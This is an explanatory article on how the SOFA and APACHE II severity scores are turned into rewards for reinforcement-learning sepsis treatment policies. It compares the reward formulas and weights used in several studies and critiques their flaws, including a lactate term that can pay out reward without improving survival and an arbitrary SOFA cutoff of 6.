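# SOFA and APACHE II Scores as Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Intensive Care

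## The two scores and how a treatment policy is learned

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards which action to take in each situation. Researchers have applied it to intensive care records, mostly to find better ways of treating sepsis (an infection that has led to organ failure) and of setting mechanical ventilators. Survival matters most to these patients, but it is recorded only at the end of the hospital stay, so many studies also reward the program whenever a severity score improves during the stay. The score is usually the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) and sometimes the second version of the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE II). Both were designed decades earlier for other purposes.

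### SOFA

SOFA came out of a consensus meeting in 1994. Vincent, Moreno and colleagues (1996), in *The SOFA (Sepsis-related Organ Failure Assessment) score to describe organ dysfunction/failure*, published it for a working group of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine. The aim, as Lambden, Laterre and colleagues recount in *The SOFA score* (2019), was to describe organ failure over time in numbers, as objectively as possible, for groups of patients and even for single patients. Each of six organ systems scores from 0 (normal) to 4 (worst), so the total runs from 0 to 24. Lambden and colleagues give these cut points:

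| Organ system and measurement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs: PaO₂/FiO₂ (mmHg) | over 400 | under 400 | under 300 | under 200, with respiratory support | under 100, with respiratory support |
| Nervous system: Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | under 6 |
| Circulation: mean arterial pressure (MAP), or drug dose in μg per kg of body weight per minute | MAP over 70 mmHg | MAP under 70 mmHg | dopamine up to 5, or any dose of dobutamine | dopamine over 5, or epinephrine or norepinephrine up to 0.1 | dopamine over 15, or epinephrine or norepinephrine over 0.1 |
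| Liver: bilirubin (mg/dl) | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | over 12.0 |
| Clotting: platelets (thousands per μl) | over 150 | under 150 | under 100 | under 50 | under 20 |
| Kidneys: creatinine (mg/dl) or urine output | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9, or urine under 500 ml a day | over 5.0, or urine under 200 ml a day |

PaO₂/FiO₂ is the oxygen pressure in the arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A low ratio means the lungs pass little of the oxygen they receive into the blood. The Glasgow Coma Scale grades consciousness from 3 to 15, with 15 for a fully alert patient. Dopamine, epinephrine and norepinephrine are vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, while dobutamine mainly strengthens the heartbeat. If a patient fits two columns of the same row, the higher score counts.

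For example, a patient with sepsis might have a PaO₂/FiO₂ of 250 (2 points), a Glasgow score of 14 (1 point), bilirubin of 1.0 (0 points), a platelet count of 120,000 (1 point) and creatinine of 2.3 (2 points). If the patient also receives norepinephrine at 0.08 μg/kg/min (3 points), the SOFA score is 9. Three of those points come from a drug dose rather than a measurement of the body, which causes problems when the score is used as a reward.

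Under the standard procedure, staff calculate the SOFA score on admission and then once for every 24 hours, using the worst value of each component in that period. In October 2025, *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* introduced a revised version with new thresholds and present-day organ-support treatments. The revision keeps the six organ systems and the grading from 0 to 4, according to *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, a guide for clinicians and researchers. Treatment-policy studies from before that date use the original version.

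SOFA's designers did not intend it to predict death, but they accepted that any measure of organ failure would have to correlate with mortality. Lambden and colleagues cite a prospective study in 16 countries that found the total score was associated with survival. A second analysis of the same patients found that mortality rose with both a patient's highest score and the increase from the admission score to that peak.

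MDCalc, an online collection of clinical calculators, warns that a SOFA score does not validate the success or failure of a therapy and should not influence medical management. The European Medicines Agency, however, accepts a change in the score as a sign of efficacy in exploratory sepsis trials. But a trial compares average changes between groups of patients, usually over days, whereas a reinforcement-learning study may base a reward on one patient's change over four hours. The score's urine thresholds are amounts per day, so that part of the score has no four-hour definition.

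Small changes are also hard to measure reliably. Lambden and colleagues report a single-centre Finnish study in which only 48% of clinicians' total scores exactly matched the gold standard, with a mean difference of 0.66 points. Software that computes SOFA from a database avoids addition errors, but it still relies on the bedside assessment of consciousness, which was the least accurate component in the Finnish study, correct in only 70% of cases.

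### APACHE II

*APACHE II* (Knaus, Draper and colleagues, 1985) introduced a score for sorting patients by prognosis and comparing therapies or hospitals. In 5,815 intensive care admissions at 13 hospitals, higher scores were closely associated with a higher risk of death in hospital.

Most APACHE II points come from twelve physiological measurements, each scored at its worst value during the patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. Nearly all of them score points for values that are too low as well as too high, because a heart rate of 35 is as alarming as one of 185. The table below, drawn from the Merck Manual's *Acute Physiologic Assessment and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II Scoring System*, shows the range that scores 0 and the extremes that score 4. Values in between score 1 to 3.

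| Measurement | 0 points | 4 points, high side | 4 points, low side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core temperature (°C) | 36–38.4 | 41 or more | 29.9 or less |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 70–109 | 160 or more | 49 or less |
| Heart rate (per minute) | 70–109 | 180 or more | 39 or less |
| Respiratory rate (per minute) | 12–24 | 50 or more | 5 or less |
| Oxygenation (mmHg): gradient between lungs and arterial blood if the patient breathes 50% oxygen or more, otherwise arterial oxygen pressure | gradient under 200, or pressure over 70 | gradient of 500 or more | pressure under 55 |
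| Arterial pH | 7.33–7.49 | 7.7 or more | under 7.15 |
| Sodium (mmol/l) | 130–149 | 180 or more | 110 or less |
| Potassium (mmol/l) | 3.5–5.4 | 7 or more | under 2.5 |
| Creatinine (mg/dl) | 0.6–1.4 | 3.5 or more | none (under 0.6 scores 2) |
| Hematocrit (%) | 30–45.9 | 60 or more | under 20 |
| White blood cells (thousands per μl) | 3–14.9 | 40 or more | under 1 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | none | 11 (each point below 15 adds one) |

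Creatinine counts double in acute renal failure, and the coma item can add up to 12 points, so the physiological part has a maximum of 60. Age adds nothing up to 44 years, 2 points from 45 to 54, 3 from 55 to 64, 5 from 65 to 74 and 6 from 75 onwards. Severe chronic illness adds 2 points after planned surgery and 5 points after emergency surgery or if the patient had no surgery. The maximum total score is therefore 71.

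The definition of chronic illness is narrow. *Severity of illness* (Lockrem, Lopez and colleagues, 1991) lists the qualifying conditions, which must have been present before the hospital stay. They include biopsy-proven cirrhosis with documented portal hypertension, chronic dialysis and a suppressed immune system.

Users convert an APACHE II score into a risk of death with a logistic regression equation that also includes a coefficient for the patient's diagnosis. Adding up the individual risks gives the expected number of deaths in a group. Lockrem and colleagues did this for 613 patients in a surgical intensive care unit at the Cleveland Clinic. Based on the patients' condition on arrival, APACHE II predicted about 140 deaths, but 96 patients died, a ratio of actual to predicted deaths of 0.68.

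They thought the prediction was "not particularly useful" for a single patient. They also stated that the physiological part reflects the patient's condition at presentation and is not meant to indicate response to treatment. Spain is slightly more favorable in *Critical Care Scoring Systems*, a reference page revised in October 2025, and describes such systems as moderately accurate for predicting individual survival but more valuable for comparing groups.

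Recalculating APACHE II every few hours departs further from its design than recalculating SOFA does, because SOFA's designers meant clinicians to repeat it. Up to 11 of APACHE II's 71 possible points are for age and chronic illness, and no treatment can lower these during a stay.

### One patient as a series of decisions

The example of the patient with a SOFA score of 9 also helps explain how a program learns a treatment policy. It follows the set-up in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), one of the early studies in this area.

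Raghu and colleagues used records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Many later studies use its successor, MIMIC-IV; *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* uses a release that covers 2008 to 2022. Raghu and colleagues selected 17,898 patients with sepsis, of whom 15,583 survived and 2,315 died. This selection already relied on SOFA, because the current definition of sepsis combines a suspected infection with a rise of at least two SOFA points. For each patient, they kept the data from up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis until 48 hours after it, and divided this period into 4-hour windows, giving at most 18 steps.

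The *state* describes the patient at one step. Here it is a list of 48 numbers, including age, blood pressure, heart rate, laboratory values, fluid output and the SOFA score itself. When a window held several readings of the same variable, the researchers averaged or summed them.

The *action* is the treatment in that window. Raghu and colleagues considered two treatments, intravenous fluid and vasopressors, and sorted the doses of each into five levels, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of the doses that doctors had given. Each action combines a fluid level with a vasopressor level, so there are 25 possible actions. The example patient's doctors might choose fluid level 3 with vasopressor level 2, then choose again four hours later based on a new list of 48 numbers. The actions don't include antibiotics or removing the source of infection, although survival depends on them too.

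A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action. The doctors' own habits are a policy, and the researchers hope to find a better one. The *reward*, a number the program receives at each step, determines which policy counts as better. If only survival counts, every step earns 0 except the last, which earns the terminal reward. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) reports that a well-known 2018 sepsis study by Komorowski and colleagues set this reward at +100 for survival and −100 for death.

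The program is trained to maximize the sum of all rewards, with later rewards counting for less. It multiplies each reward by the *discount factor*, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step the reward lies in the future. At the first of 18 decisions, the terminal reward is 17 steps away. With γ = 0.99, a terminal reward of 100 is then worth 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 84. With γ = 0.9, it is worth about 17, so rewards in the next few hours count for much more by comparison.

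The quantity to learn is the *Q-value*. Written Q(s, a), it is the discounted total reward to expect if the patient in state s receives action a now and the best available action at every later step. Anyone who knew the Q-values of all 25 actions would have the policy as well, since it consists of picking the action with the highest one. Q-values at neighbouring steps depend on each other through the Bellman equation:

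Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), averaged over the states s′ that may follow

Here r is the reward for the current step, and the maximum is taken over the 25 actions a′ available at the next step. The program goes through the records one step at a time, using the state, the action the doctors took, the reward and the next state. At each step it calculates the right side of the equation and moves its estimate of the left side part of the way towards that value. A table of Q-values would not work, because a list of 48 measurements rarely repeats exactly. Raghu and colleagues therefore trained a neural network that takes in the 48 measurements and outputs 25 Q-values, one for each action. They split the network's estimate into two parts, one for how good the patient's state is regardless of the action and one for how much the chosen action adds, so that a treatment does not look good just because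 the patient was close to discharge.

A program learns a video game by trying moves and observing the results. Riachi and colleagues point out that such trials would be infeasible or unethical with septic patients, so the program has to learn from a fixed set of old records, which is called *offline reinforcement learning*. Records of mediocre treatment can in principle yield a better policy because the Bellman equation uses the best next action rather than the one the doctors took.

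If doctors seldom or never gave a certain dose to patients in a certain state, the records do not show what would have happened, and the program tends to overestimate the Q-value of that dose. A program learning a game could correct such an error by trying the move, but a program learning only from records cannot try the dose. The records also reflect the doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, give the example of severely ill patients who receive fluids earlier than others and still fare worse. Unless the analysis adjusts for how ill the patients were, giving fluids early will look harmful.

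### One outcome for eighteen decisions

Suppose the doctors gave the example patient too much fluid in the seventh window, then noticed and corrected the mistake in the ninth. The other sixteen decisions made little difference, and the patient survived. The record contains a single reward of +100 for all eighteen decisions, so apart from the discount, the mistake gets as much credit as the correction. Working out which decisions contributed to the outcome is called the credit assignment problem, and *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) counts it among the fundamental issues of the field.

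With enough patients the mistake would show up, because among similar patients those given too much fluid would die more often. But 25 possible actions at each of 18 steps allow about 10²⁵ different courses of treatment, and the data cover only 17,898 patients. The Bellman equation makes this problem much smaller by letting the program compare single steps instead of whole courses. To do this, the program passes the terminal reward backwards from step to step, which can be slow.

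A simplified example uses a table of Q-values instead of a network. All the values start at 0, and each update moves an estimate one tenth of the way to its target. The program goes through the surviving patient's record from beginning to end. On the first pass, only the value of the last decision changes, from 0 to 10. On the second pass, the decision before it has a target of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so its value moves to about 1. The value of the first decision does not change until the eighteenth pass, and then only by a tiny amount. Extra passes take little computing time, but each estimate is built on another estimate, so errors spread back to earlier decisions along with the reward. Raghu and colleagues note that networks trained this way often overestimate Q-values, and they modified theirs to counter this.

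The terminal reward is also noisy. The data end 48 hours after the onset of sepsis, and a patient may die later for reasons that have little to do with the first day's fluid dose. Only 13% of the patients died, so there are few deaths to learn from. Riachi and colleagues conclude that such all-or-nothing rewards increase the amount of data needed for learning and make credit assignment harder.

A severity score eases the problem because it supplies a number at every step. If a patient's SOFA score falls from 9 to 7 in the four hours after the third decision, an intermediate reward for that fall reaches the third decision in a single update, without passing through fifteen later estimates. Raghu and colleagues built such a reward. They penalised high and rising SOFA scores, rewarded falling ones and did the same for changes in lactate, a blood value that rises when tissues lack oxygen. They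 argued that SOFA summarises the extent of organ failure and so can stand in for the patient's health.

The main support for that argument is the scores' association with mortality. If patients whose organs get worse die more often, a reward for a falling score should mostly favor the same treatments as a reward for survival. The evidence comes from patients under ordinary care, whose doctors were not choosing treatments to lower a score, but most other candidate rewards have less evidence behind them.

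SOFA also has the advantage of being familiar. Gottesman and colleagues hold that rewards require input from clinicians, and intensive care staff who use SOFA in daily monitoring can judge whether a penalty for a two-point rise is sensible far more easily than they could check a computer-generated formula. SOFA was also already one of the 48 numbers in the state, so the researchers could add the reward without collecting new data.

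## How SOFA is turned into a reward

In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) based the reward on survival alone, with a terminal reward of +15 if the patient survived and −15 if the patient died. Later that year, largely the same group used the same 17,898 patients in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They kept the terminal reward and added an intermediate reward based on SOFA and lactate. Other groups were still using that intermediate reward in 2026, and several have changed its weights.

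### The formula

For every step except the last, Raghu and colleagues calculate the reward as

r = −0.025 × [SOFA′ = SOFA and SOFA′ > 0] − 0.125 × (SOFA′ − SOFA) − 2 × tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

SOFA and lactate are the values in the current four-hour window, and SOFA′ and lactate′ are those in the next one. The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside them is true and 0 otherwise.

The first term subtracts a small penalty of 0.025 from the reward if the SOFA score is the same in both windows. The penalty doesn't apply when the score is 0, because there is no organ failure left to improve.

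The second is a change term, which subtracts 0.125 from the reward for each point SOFA rises and adds 0.125 for each point it falls.

The third term does the same for lactate, but first passes the change through the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). This function barely alters small changes (tanh 0.1 is 0.0997) and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones (tanh 4 is 0.9993). This term therefore changes the reward by at most 2, however far lactate moves in one step.

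Suppose a patient's SOFA score falls from 8 to 7 while lactate falls from 3.0 to 2.5 mmol/l. The score has changed, so the first term is 0. The second is −0.125 × (−1) = 0.125. The third is −2 × tanh(−0.5) = 0.92, so the total reward for the step is about 1.05. Had SOFA stayed at 8, the reward would still have been 0.90.

Raghu and colleagues explain the shape of the formula better than its numbers. They limited the intermediate reward so that it "would not eclipse" the terminal one. They chose tanh because the largest lactate changes between windows were far bigger than the average and would otherwise have produced extreme rewards. About the three weights, they say only that they tried several values. They set the terminal reward at 15 because rewards of that size helped keep the network's training stable, and they discouraged Q-values beyond ±20 for a similar reason.

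### Lactate outweighs SOFA

In the worked example, lactate accounted for 88% of a reward that is often described as SOFA-based. Its share is similar with other plausible numbers. The table shows how much SOFA would have to improve to give the same reward as each fall in lactate.

| Fall in lactate between two windows (mmol/l) | Reward | Fall in SOFA that earns as much (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
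| 0.5 | 0.92 | 7.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.52 | 12.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.93 | 15.4 |
| 4.0 | 2.00 | 16.0 |

Laboratories usually report lactate to one decimal place, and the smallest reportable change, 0.1, changes the reward more than a whole SOFA point does. The penalty for an unchanged SOFA score is even smaller, and a fall in lactate of little more than 0.01 cancels it.

SOFA also changes less often than lactate, because it counts in whole points and each point covers a wide range of values. *TECM* (2025), a study of heparin treatment in surgical sepsis, calls the score too crude for a reward for this reason. Platelet counts of 102 and 149 (in thousands per μl) both score 1 point, while a count of 99 scores 2. A patient could lose almost a third of their platelets without any effect on the reward, then lose a few more and incur the full penalty. Many real changes over four hours stay within one of these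 ranges, so the SOFA part of the reward is just −0.025, while lactate can change by any amount.

Lactate may well be a sensible target, since low blood pressure can raise it and both fluids and vasopressors are meant to restore blood pressure. But the usual justification for this kind of reward is that SOFA is associated with mortality and familiar to doctors, which supports only a small part of what the program is trained to maximize. A clinician could approve of "a penalty for rising SOFA scores" without approving of a reward in which a lactate change of 0.5 counts for more (0.92) than an organ system's recovery from the worst grade to normal (4 × 0.125 = 0.5).

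### A high score costs no more than a low one

The formula has no term that grows with the SOFA score itself, although the paper describes its reward as penalising high scores as well as rising ones. The level of the score matters only in the condition attached to the first term, which separates a score of 0 from all others. The program loses 0.025 if a patient stays at 20 for one step, and the same amount if a patient stays at 1. Raghu and colleagues may have meant this term as their penalty for high scores, but it penalises lack of change.

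The SOFA reward barely distinguishes early improvement from late improvement. Suppose two patients start with a SOFA score of 12 and end the 72-hour record at 4. The first improves by eight points in the first step and stays at 4 for the other sixteen. The second stays at 12 for sixteen steps and improves only in the last one before the terminal reward. Each gains 8 × 0.125 = 1.0 for the improvement and loses 16 × 0.025 = 0.4 for the unchanged steps, so both receive 0.6 from SOFA, even though the second spent more than two extra days with severe organ failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first patient's total is about 0.15 higher, which is 1% of the reward for survival.

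The totals match because the changes add up to the difference between the first score and the last, whatever happens in between. A program therefore cannot collect reward by making SOFA go up and down, since each rise cancels the reward from the matching fall, apart from a small effect of discounting. In this respect the change term resembles potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards that leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions, although that method also includes the discount factor in its formula. SOFA can fall by no more than 24 points over a stay, so the change term can contribute at most 3 points to the total reward, compared with 15 for survival.

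Because an unchanged score is penalized, rises and falls in the score don't quite cancel. A score that stays at 7 incurs the penalty at every step, while one that alternates between 7 and 8 avoids it. The amounts are tiny, but they favor an unstable patient over a stable one whose score is never worse.

### The lactate loophole

Changes in lactate do not cancel in this way, because tanh shrinks a large change much more than a small one. Suppose lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four:

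- the rise of 4 costs 2 × tanh(4) = 2.00
- the four falls of 1 earn 4 × 2 × tanh(1) = 6.09

Lactate is back at its starting value, and the program has received a reward of about 4.1. It would have received nothing from this term if lactate had stayed at 2. Discounting at 0.99 per step reduces the gain only to 3.9, about a quarter of the reward for survival. The reverse sequence, a slow rise followed by a sudden recovery, loses 4.1. The rewards for two patients with the same starting, peak and final lactate can therefore differ by about 8 points.

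In principle, the Bellman equation could pass such a gain back to the treatment that came before the jump. If a dose tended to raise lactate sharply and the patient then recovered over the next sixteen hours, the dose's Q-value would include both the single loss and the four later gains. It would have a higher Q-value than a dose that kept lactate steady, provided the chance of survival was the same. The limit of ±20 on Q-values would not prevent this, since 15 + 4.1 is below 20.

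The loophole follows from arithmetic, and nobody is known to have found a policy that exploits it. Such a policy might not arise, because an offline program can learn the pattern only if the records contain it. A sharp rise in lactate also tends to accompany a real deterioration, and survival and death are 30 points apart, so an increase of about 14 percentage points in the risk of death would cancel the gain. Exploitation is more likely if a program trains on simulated patients, because it can try sequences of treatment that no doctor ever gave.

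The uneven treatment of large and small changes also affects patients who simply get better. If lactate falls evenly from 10 to 1 over 17 steps, the program receives a total of about 16.5, which is more than the 15 for survival. If lactate falls by the same amount in one step, the program receives 2. Raghu and colleagues aimed to keep the intermediate reward below the terminal one. This is true of any single step, but the sum over a stay can exceed the terminal reward.

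### Later versions

*medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three terms, citing Raghu and colleagues. The program first learns from 21,233 patients in MIMIC-IV how a patient's condition develops under treatment, then trains its policy partly on courses of illness that it simulates.

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the formula, including the ±15. Its system, SepsisAgent, is a large language model that proposes doses of fluid and vasopressor, receives a simulator's prediction for each and then decides. It too learns by trial and error on simulated patients. Wu, Yan and colleagues added penalties of 10 and 5 points, multiplied the total by 0.1 and limited the result to between −2 and 2. A death that coincided with the larger penalty would score −2.5 but count as −2. Multiplying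 all rewards by the same positive number does not affect which policy is best, but limiting them can.

The formula also serves as a baseline for other rewards. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) compare their own reward with several baselines, including a SOFA and lactate reward with the tanh term.

Other papers change the terms or the weights. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) replaces the penalty for an unchanged SOFA score with a term based on the score itself. It covers 6,660 patients during the first 24 hours of sepsis, in two-hour windows. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) keeps only the change in SOFA and the terminal reward. *Optimizing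 Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) adopts that simpler form and the learning algorithm for 2,745 patients with brain injuries. Its program chooses target ranges for blood pressure and temperature every two hours.

The last column of the table divides the reward for survival by the reward for one point of SOFA improvement.

| Study | Penalty for a high or unchanged score | Reward per point that SOFA falls | Lactate term | Terminal reward | SOFA points worth as much as survival |
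|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues, 2017 | 0.025 if unchanged and above 0 | 0.125 | −2 × tanh(change) | ±15, survival of the intensive care stay | 120 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | 0.1 × SOFA at every step | 1 | −2 × tanh(change) intended; zero as printed | ±25, survival of the intensive care stay | 25 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | none | 0.6 | none | ±24, survival to 90 days | 40 |
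| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | none | 0.3 | none | ±50, survival to 28 days | 167 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | if unchanged and above 0; weight not given | not given | tanh(change); weight not given | size not given; survival to 90 days | unknown |

The weight of a SOFA point relative to survival varies almost sevenfold among the four studies that report their reward values. Zhang and colleagues used the same algorithm as Wu and colleagues had in 2023, but halved the SOFA weight and roughly doubled the terminal reward, so a SOFA point counts for about a quarter as much relative to survival. In all four studies, even the largest possible fall in SOFA, 24 points, would earn less than survival. It would earn a reward of 3 under Raghu and colleagues' weights, 24 under Wang and colleagues', 14.4 under Wu and colleagues' and 7.2 under Zhang and colleagues'.

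Wang and colleagues' level term would subtract 7.6 points over 17 steps for the imaginary patient who went from 12 to 4 early, and 20.4 for the one who made the same improvement late. A fall from 8 to 7 gives a reward of only 0.2 before lactate is counted, because the formula adds 1 for the change and subtracts 0.8 for the starting score of 8. The same one-point improvement from 12 gives −0.2. The program can still learn from this, because it compares treatments given in the same state, and staying at 12 would have given −1.2.

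A level term has its own drawback. The penalty builds up with every step, so the program avoids many hours of penalties if a patient dies early. Only a large enough terminal reward makes up for that. Wang and colleagues' terminal reward is large enough, since survival and death are 50 points apart, while a patient who stays at a SOFA score of 15 for the eleven steps before the last one loses 16.5 points.

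*Offline Deep Q∗ Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) bases its reward only on the level of the SOFA score. The reward at each step is the negative of the next score, so a score of 8 gives −8, and there is no separate term for lactate or survival. The study sets the discount factor at 0.7, on the grounds that early treatment matters most in sepsis, so a score six steps ahead counts for only 12% of its value. This reward does penalise high scores, as Raghu and colleagues had described, but good performance on it shows only that a policy is expected to lower SOFA over the next few steps.

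The lactate term in Wang and colleagues' paper almost certainly contains a misprint. The equation subtracts the next lactate value from itself instead of subtracting the current value from the next. The difference is always 0, and tanh(0) is 0, so anyone who programs the equation as printed will train a policy with a reward that ignores lactate. In the intended version, a lactate fall of 0.5 would add 0.92 to the reward and a SOFA fall of one point would add 1, so their weights would be much closer than in the original formula.

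Their shorter windows also change the effect of the lactate weight, although it is still −2. If lactate falls by 1 over four hours, a program with four-hour windows receives a reward of 1.52. With two-hour windows and a fall of 0.5 in each, it receives 1.85. A penalty applied at every step, such as the level term, adds up to twice as much over the same four hours. The SOFA change term is the only part of the intermediate reward that does not depend on the window length, so researchers who copy weights between studies also need to check the step length.

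The original study used SOFA in both the state and the reward. Wu and colleagues (2023) and Zhang and colleagues used it only in the reward. Their networks therefore have to predict changes in a score they do not receive, although they do receive most of the measurements used to calculate it.

### Where the weights came from

Wang and colleagues, like Raghu and colleagues, justify their weights by saying that they tried several. Wu and colleagues took 0.6 and 24 from earlier work on controlling patients' vital signs. Zhang and colleagues give no reason for using 0.3 and 50. According to Xu and colleagues, clinicians set the weights and the terminal reward for medDreamer. That would be a better basis than trial and error by programmers, but the paper doesn't report the numbers or how the clinicians chose them, so other doctors cannot judge whether they agree.

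*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* gives the clearest reasoning. Its terminal reward is +1 or −1. For the intermediate reward, the researchers divide the fall in SOFA by 4, limit the result to between −1 and 1, and multiply it by 0.1. One SOFA point is therefore worth 0.025, and SOFA can add or subtract at most 0.10 per step. A similar term for blood sugar above 180 mg/dl has a limit of 0.05. The stated purpose of both limits is to keep the intermediate rewards from overriding death or survival.

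A fall of 24 points, taken in steps of four or fewer, earns 0.6, which is less than the 1 for survival. The limit partly reopens the lactate loophole, because a SOFA rise of 8 points in one step is penalized by only 0.10, while two falls of 4 earn 0.20. Jumps of that size should be rare, and the net gain is only a tenth of the reward for survival. The researchers also offered this reward in addition to one based on survival alone, so they could compare the two.

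Limits of this kind keep the intermediate reward small, but they don't determine how much a SOFA point should be worth. That value could be estimated from mortality. If, purely for illustration, one extra SOFA point were associated with 3 more deaths per 100 patients, it would be worth 0.9 on Raghu and colleagues' scale, where survival and death are 30 points apart. This is about seven times the weight they chose. None of the explanations above includes such a calculation.

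Trying out several weights is hard to defend because it requires a way to tell which weights are better. Researchers who cannot try a policy on patients have to estimate from old records how well it would have done, and the usual estimate is itself a sum of rewards. If they double the weight on lactate, a policy that lowers lactate will get a higher estimate even if it saves no lives. Raghu and colleagues do not say what they compared when they chose their weights, and they warn that their estimates of the policy's value may be unreliable.

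As evidence for their intermediate reward, Xu and colleagues report that, among patients treated by doctors, mortality was lower where the expected total reward was higher. But the total includes the terminal reward, which is positive for every survivor and negative for every patient who died, so this relationship should appear even if the intermediate reward is useless. Raghu and colleagues found the same relationship in their first 2017 paper, which used no intermediate reward. A better test would leave out the terminal reward and check whether the SOFA and lactate terms alone separate survivors from patients who died.

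Wu and colleagues listed the reward among the limitations of their 2023 study and planned to consult experts on a better one. Tan and colleagues object more generally that handcrafted intermediate rewards introduce rule-of-thumb assumptions, and that the resulting policies are often inconsistent because they depend heavily on the reward's design.

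## The cutoff at a SOFA score of 6

One of these rule-of-thumb assumptions is the SOFA score at which a reward becomes a penalty. Huang, Cao and Rahmani (2022) set it at 6 in *Reinforcement Learning For Sepsis Treatment*, and at least one later study used the same cutoff.

Huang and colleagues wanted a program that recommends exact doses of fluid and vasopressor. With the usual five dose levels, the top vasopressor level in this data ran from 0.45 to 189 μg/kg/min, which leaves most of the decision to the doctor. They used 19,633 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III and kept at most the first 21 four-hour windows of each record. Their reward at each step is

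r = −0.25 × tanh(SOFA − 6) − 0.2 × (SOFA′ − SOFA)

SOFA and SOFA′ are defined as before, and the change term on the right works the same way, with a weight of 0.2 per point. The level term, with the tanh, depends only on the current score and is positive below 6, zero at 6 and negative above 6. The reward does not include lactate, so it depends only on SOFA.

Huang and colleagues justify the cutoff of 6 only by citing a 2001 study of SOFA and mortality. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) copied the reward in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, for a system that infers safe limits on doses from doctors' past decisions. They also repeated a labelling error. In both papers, the equation calls the weights λ₁ and λ₂, but the text below it gives values for λ₀ and λ₁. Fang and colleagues cite the same 2001 study but make a stronger claim,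 writing that mortality "sharply increases" once the score exceeds 6.

### The study behind the number

Ferreira, Peres Bota and colleagues (2001), in *Serial evaluation of the SOFA score to predict outcome*, followed 352 consecutive patients who spent more than 24 hours in a 31-bed medical and surgical intensive care unit at a Belgian university hospital. The study ran from April to July 1999. The researchers calculated SOFA on admission and every 48 hours until discharge, then compared mortality with each patient's initial, highest and mean score and with the changes between scores. These are their headline results:

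| Patients | Mortality |
|---|---|
| Initial score over 11 | over 80% |
| Highest score over 11 | over 80% |
| Mean score over 5 | over 80% |
| Initial score 8–11, unchanged or higher in the first 48 hours | 60% |
| Initial score 2–7, unchanged or higher in the first 48 hours | 37% |
| Initial score up to 11, lower in the first 48 hours | under 6% |

None of these groups begins or ends at 6, because patients who start at 2 and at 6 are in the same group and the next group begins at 8. Patients with scores below 6 are also at risk. MDCalc lists a mortality of 0% for an initial score of 0 or 1, but 6.4% for a score of 2 or 3.

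The best argument for the cutoff is based on the mean score. A patient who stays at 6 has a mean above 5, and more than 80% of patients with such a mean died. A penalty at every step works much like a penalty on the mean. But the mean describes a whole stay, and a score of 6 in one four-hour window does not show whether the patient will remain at 6. The argument also better supports a cutoff slightly below 6, because the level term is zero for a patient who stays at exactly 6. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues make this argument.

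For patients who started at 11 or lower, whether the score improved mattered more than its level. Fewer than 6% of those who improved in the first 48 hours died, even though some had started at 10 or 11, compared with 37% of those who started between 2 and 7 and did not improve. The reward ranks these patients in the opposite order. A patient who spends one day at 10 and the next at 8 receives about −2.5 over those twelve steps, while a patient who stays at 3 receives about +3.0. A reward only has to rank treatments for the same patient, so it can still work if it ranks different patients wrongly. But the wrong ranking comes from the level term, whose cutoff was chosen because of mortality.

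Data from 352 patients in a single unit cannot establish the exact percentages. *Describing organ dysfunction in the intensive care unit*, a study of 20,000 patients, found a smaller gap. Among patients whose score rose between the first and second day, 33.0% died in hospital, compared with 20.0% of the others. For a rise between the first and fifth day, the figures were 40.5% and 20.7%. These results support rewarding a falling score but do not help in choosing a cutoff.

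### Almost the same penalty at 9 and at 20

Even a well-placed cutoff would do little for the sickest patients, because tanh levels off within about three points of it:

| SOFA score | Level term |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.250 |
| 4 | +0.241 |
| 5 | +0.190 |
| 6 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.190 |
| 8 | −0.241 |
| 9 | −0.249 |
| 12 | −0.250 |
| 20 | −0.250 |

The reward per step is 0.38 lower for a patient with a SOFA score of 7 than for one with a score of 5. It is only 0.001 lower at a score of 20 than at a score of 9, although the SOFA score is more than twice as high.

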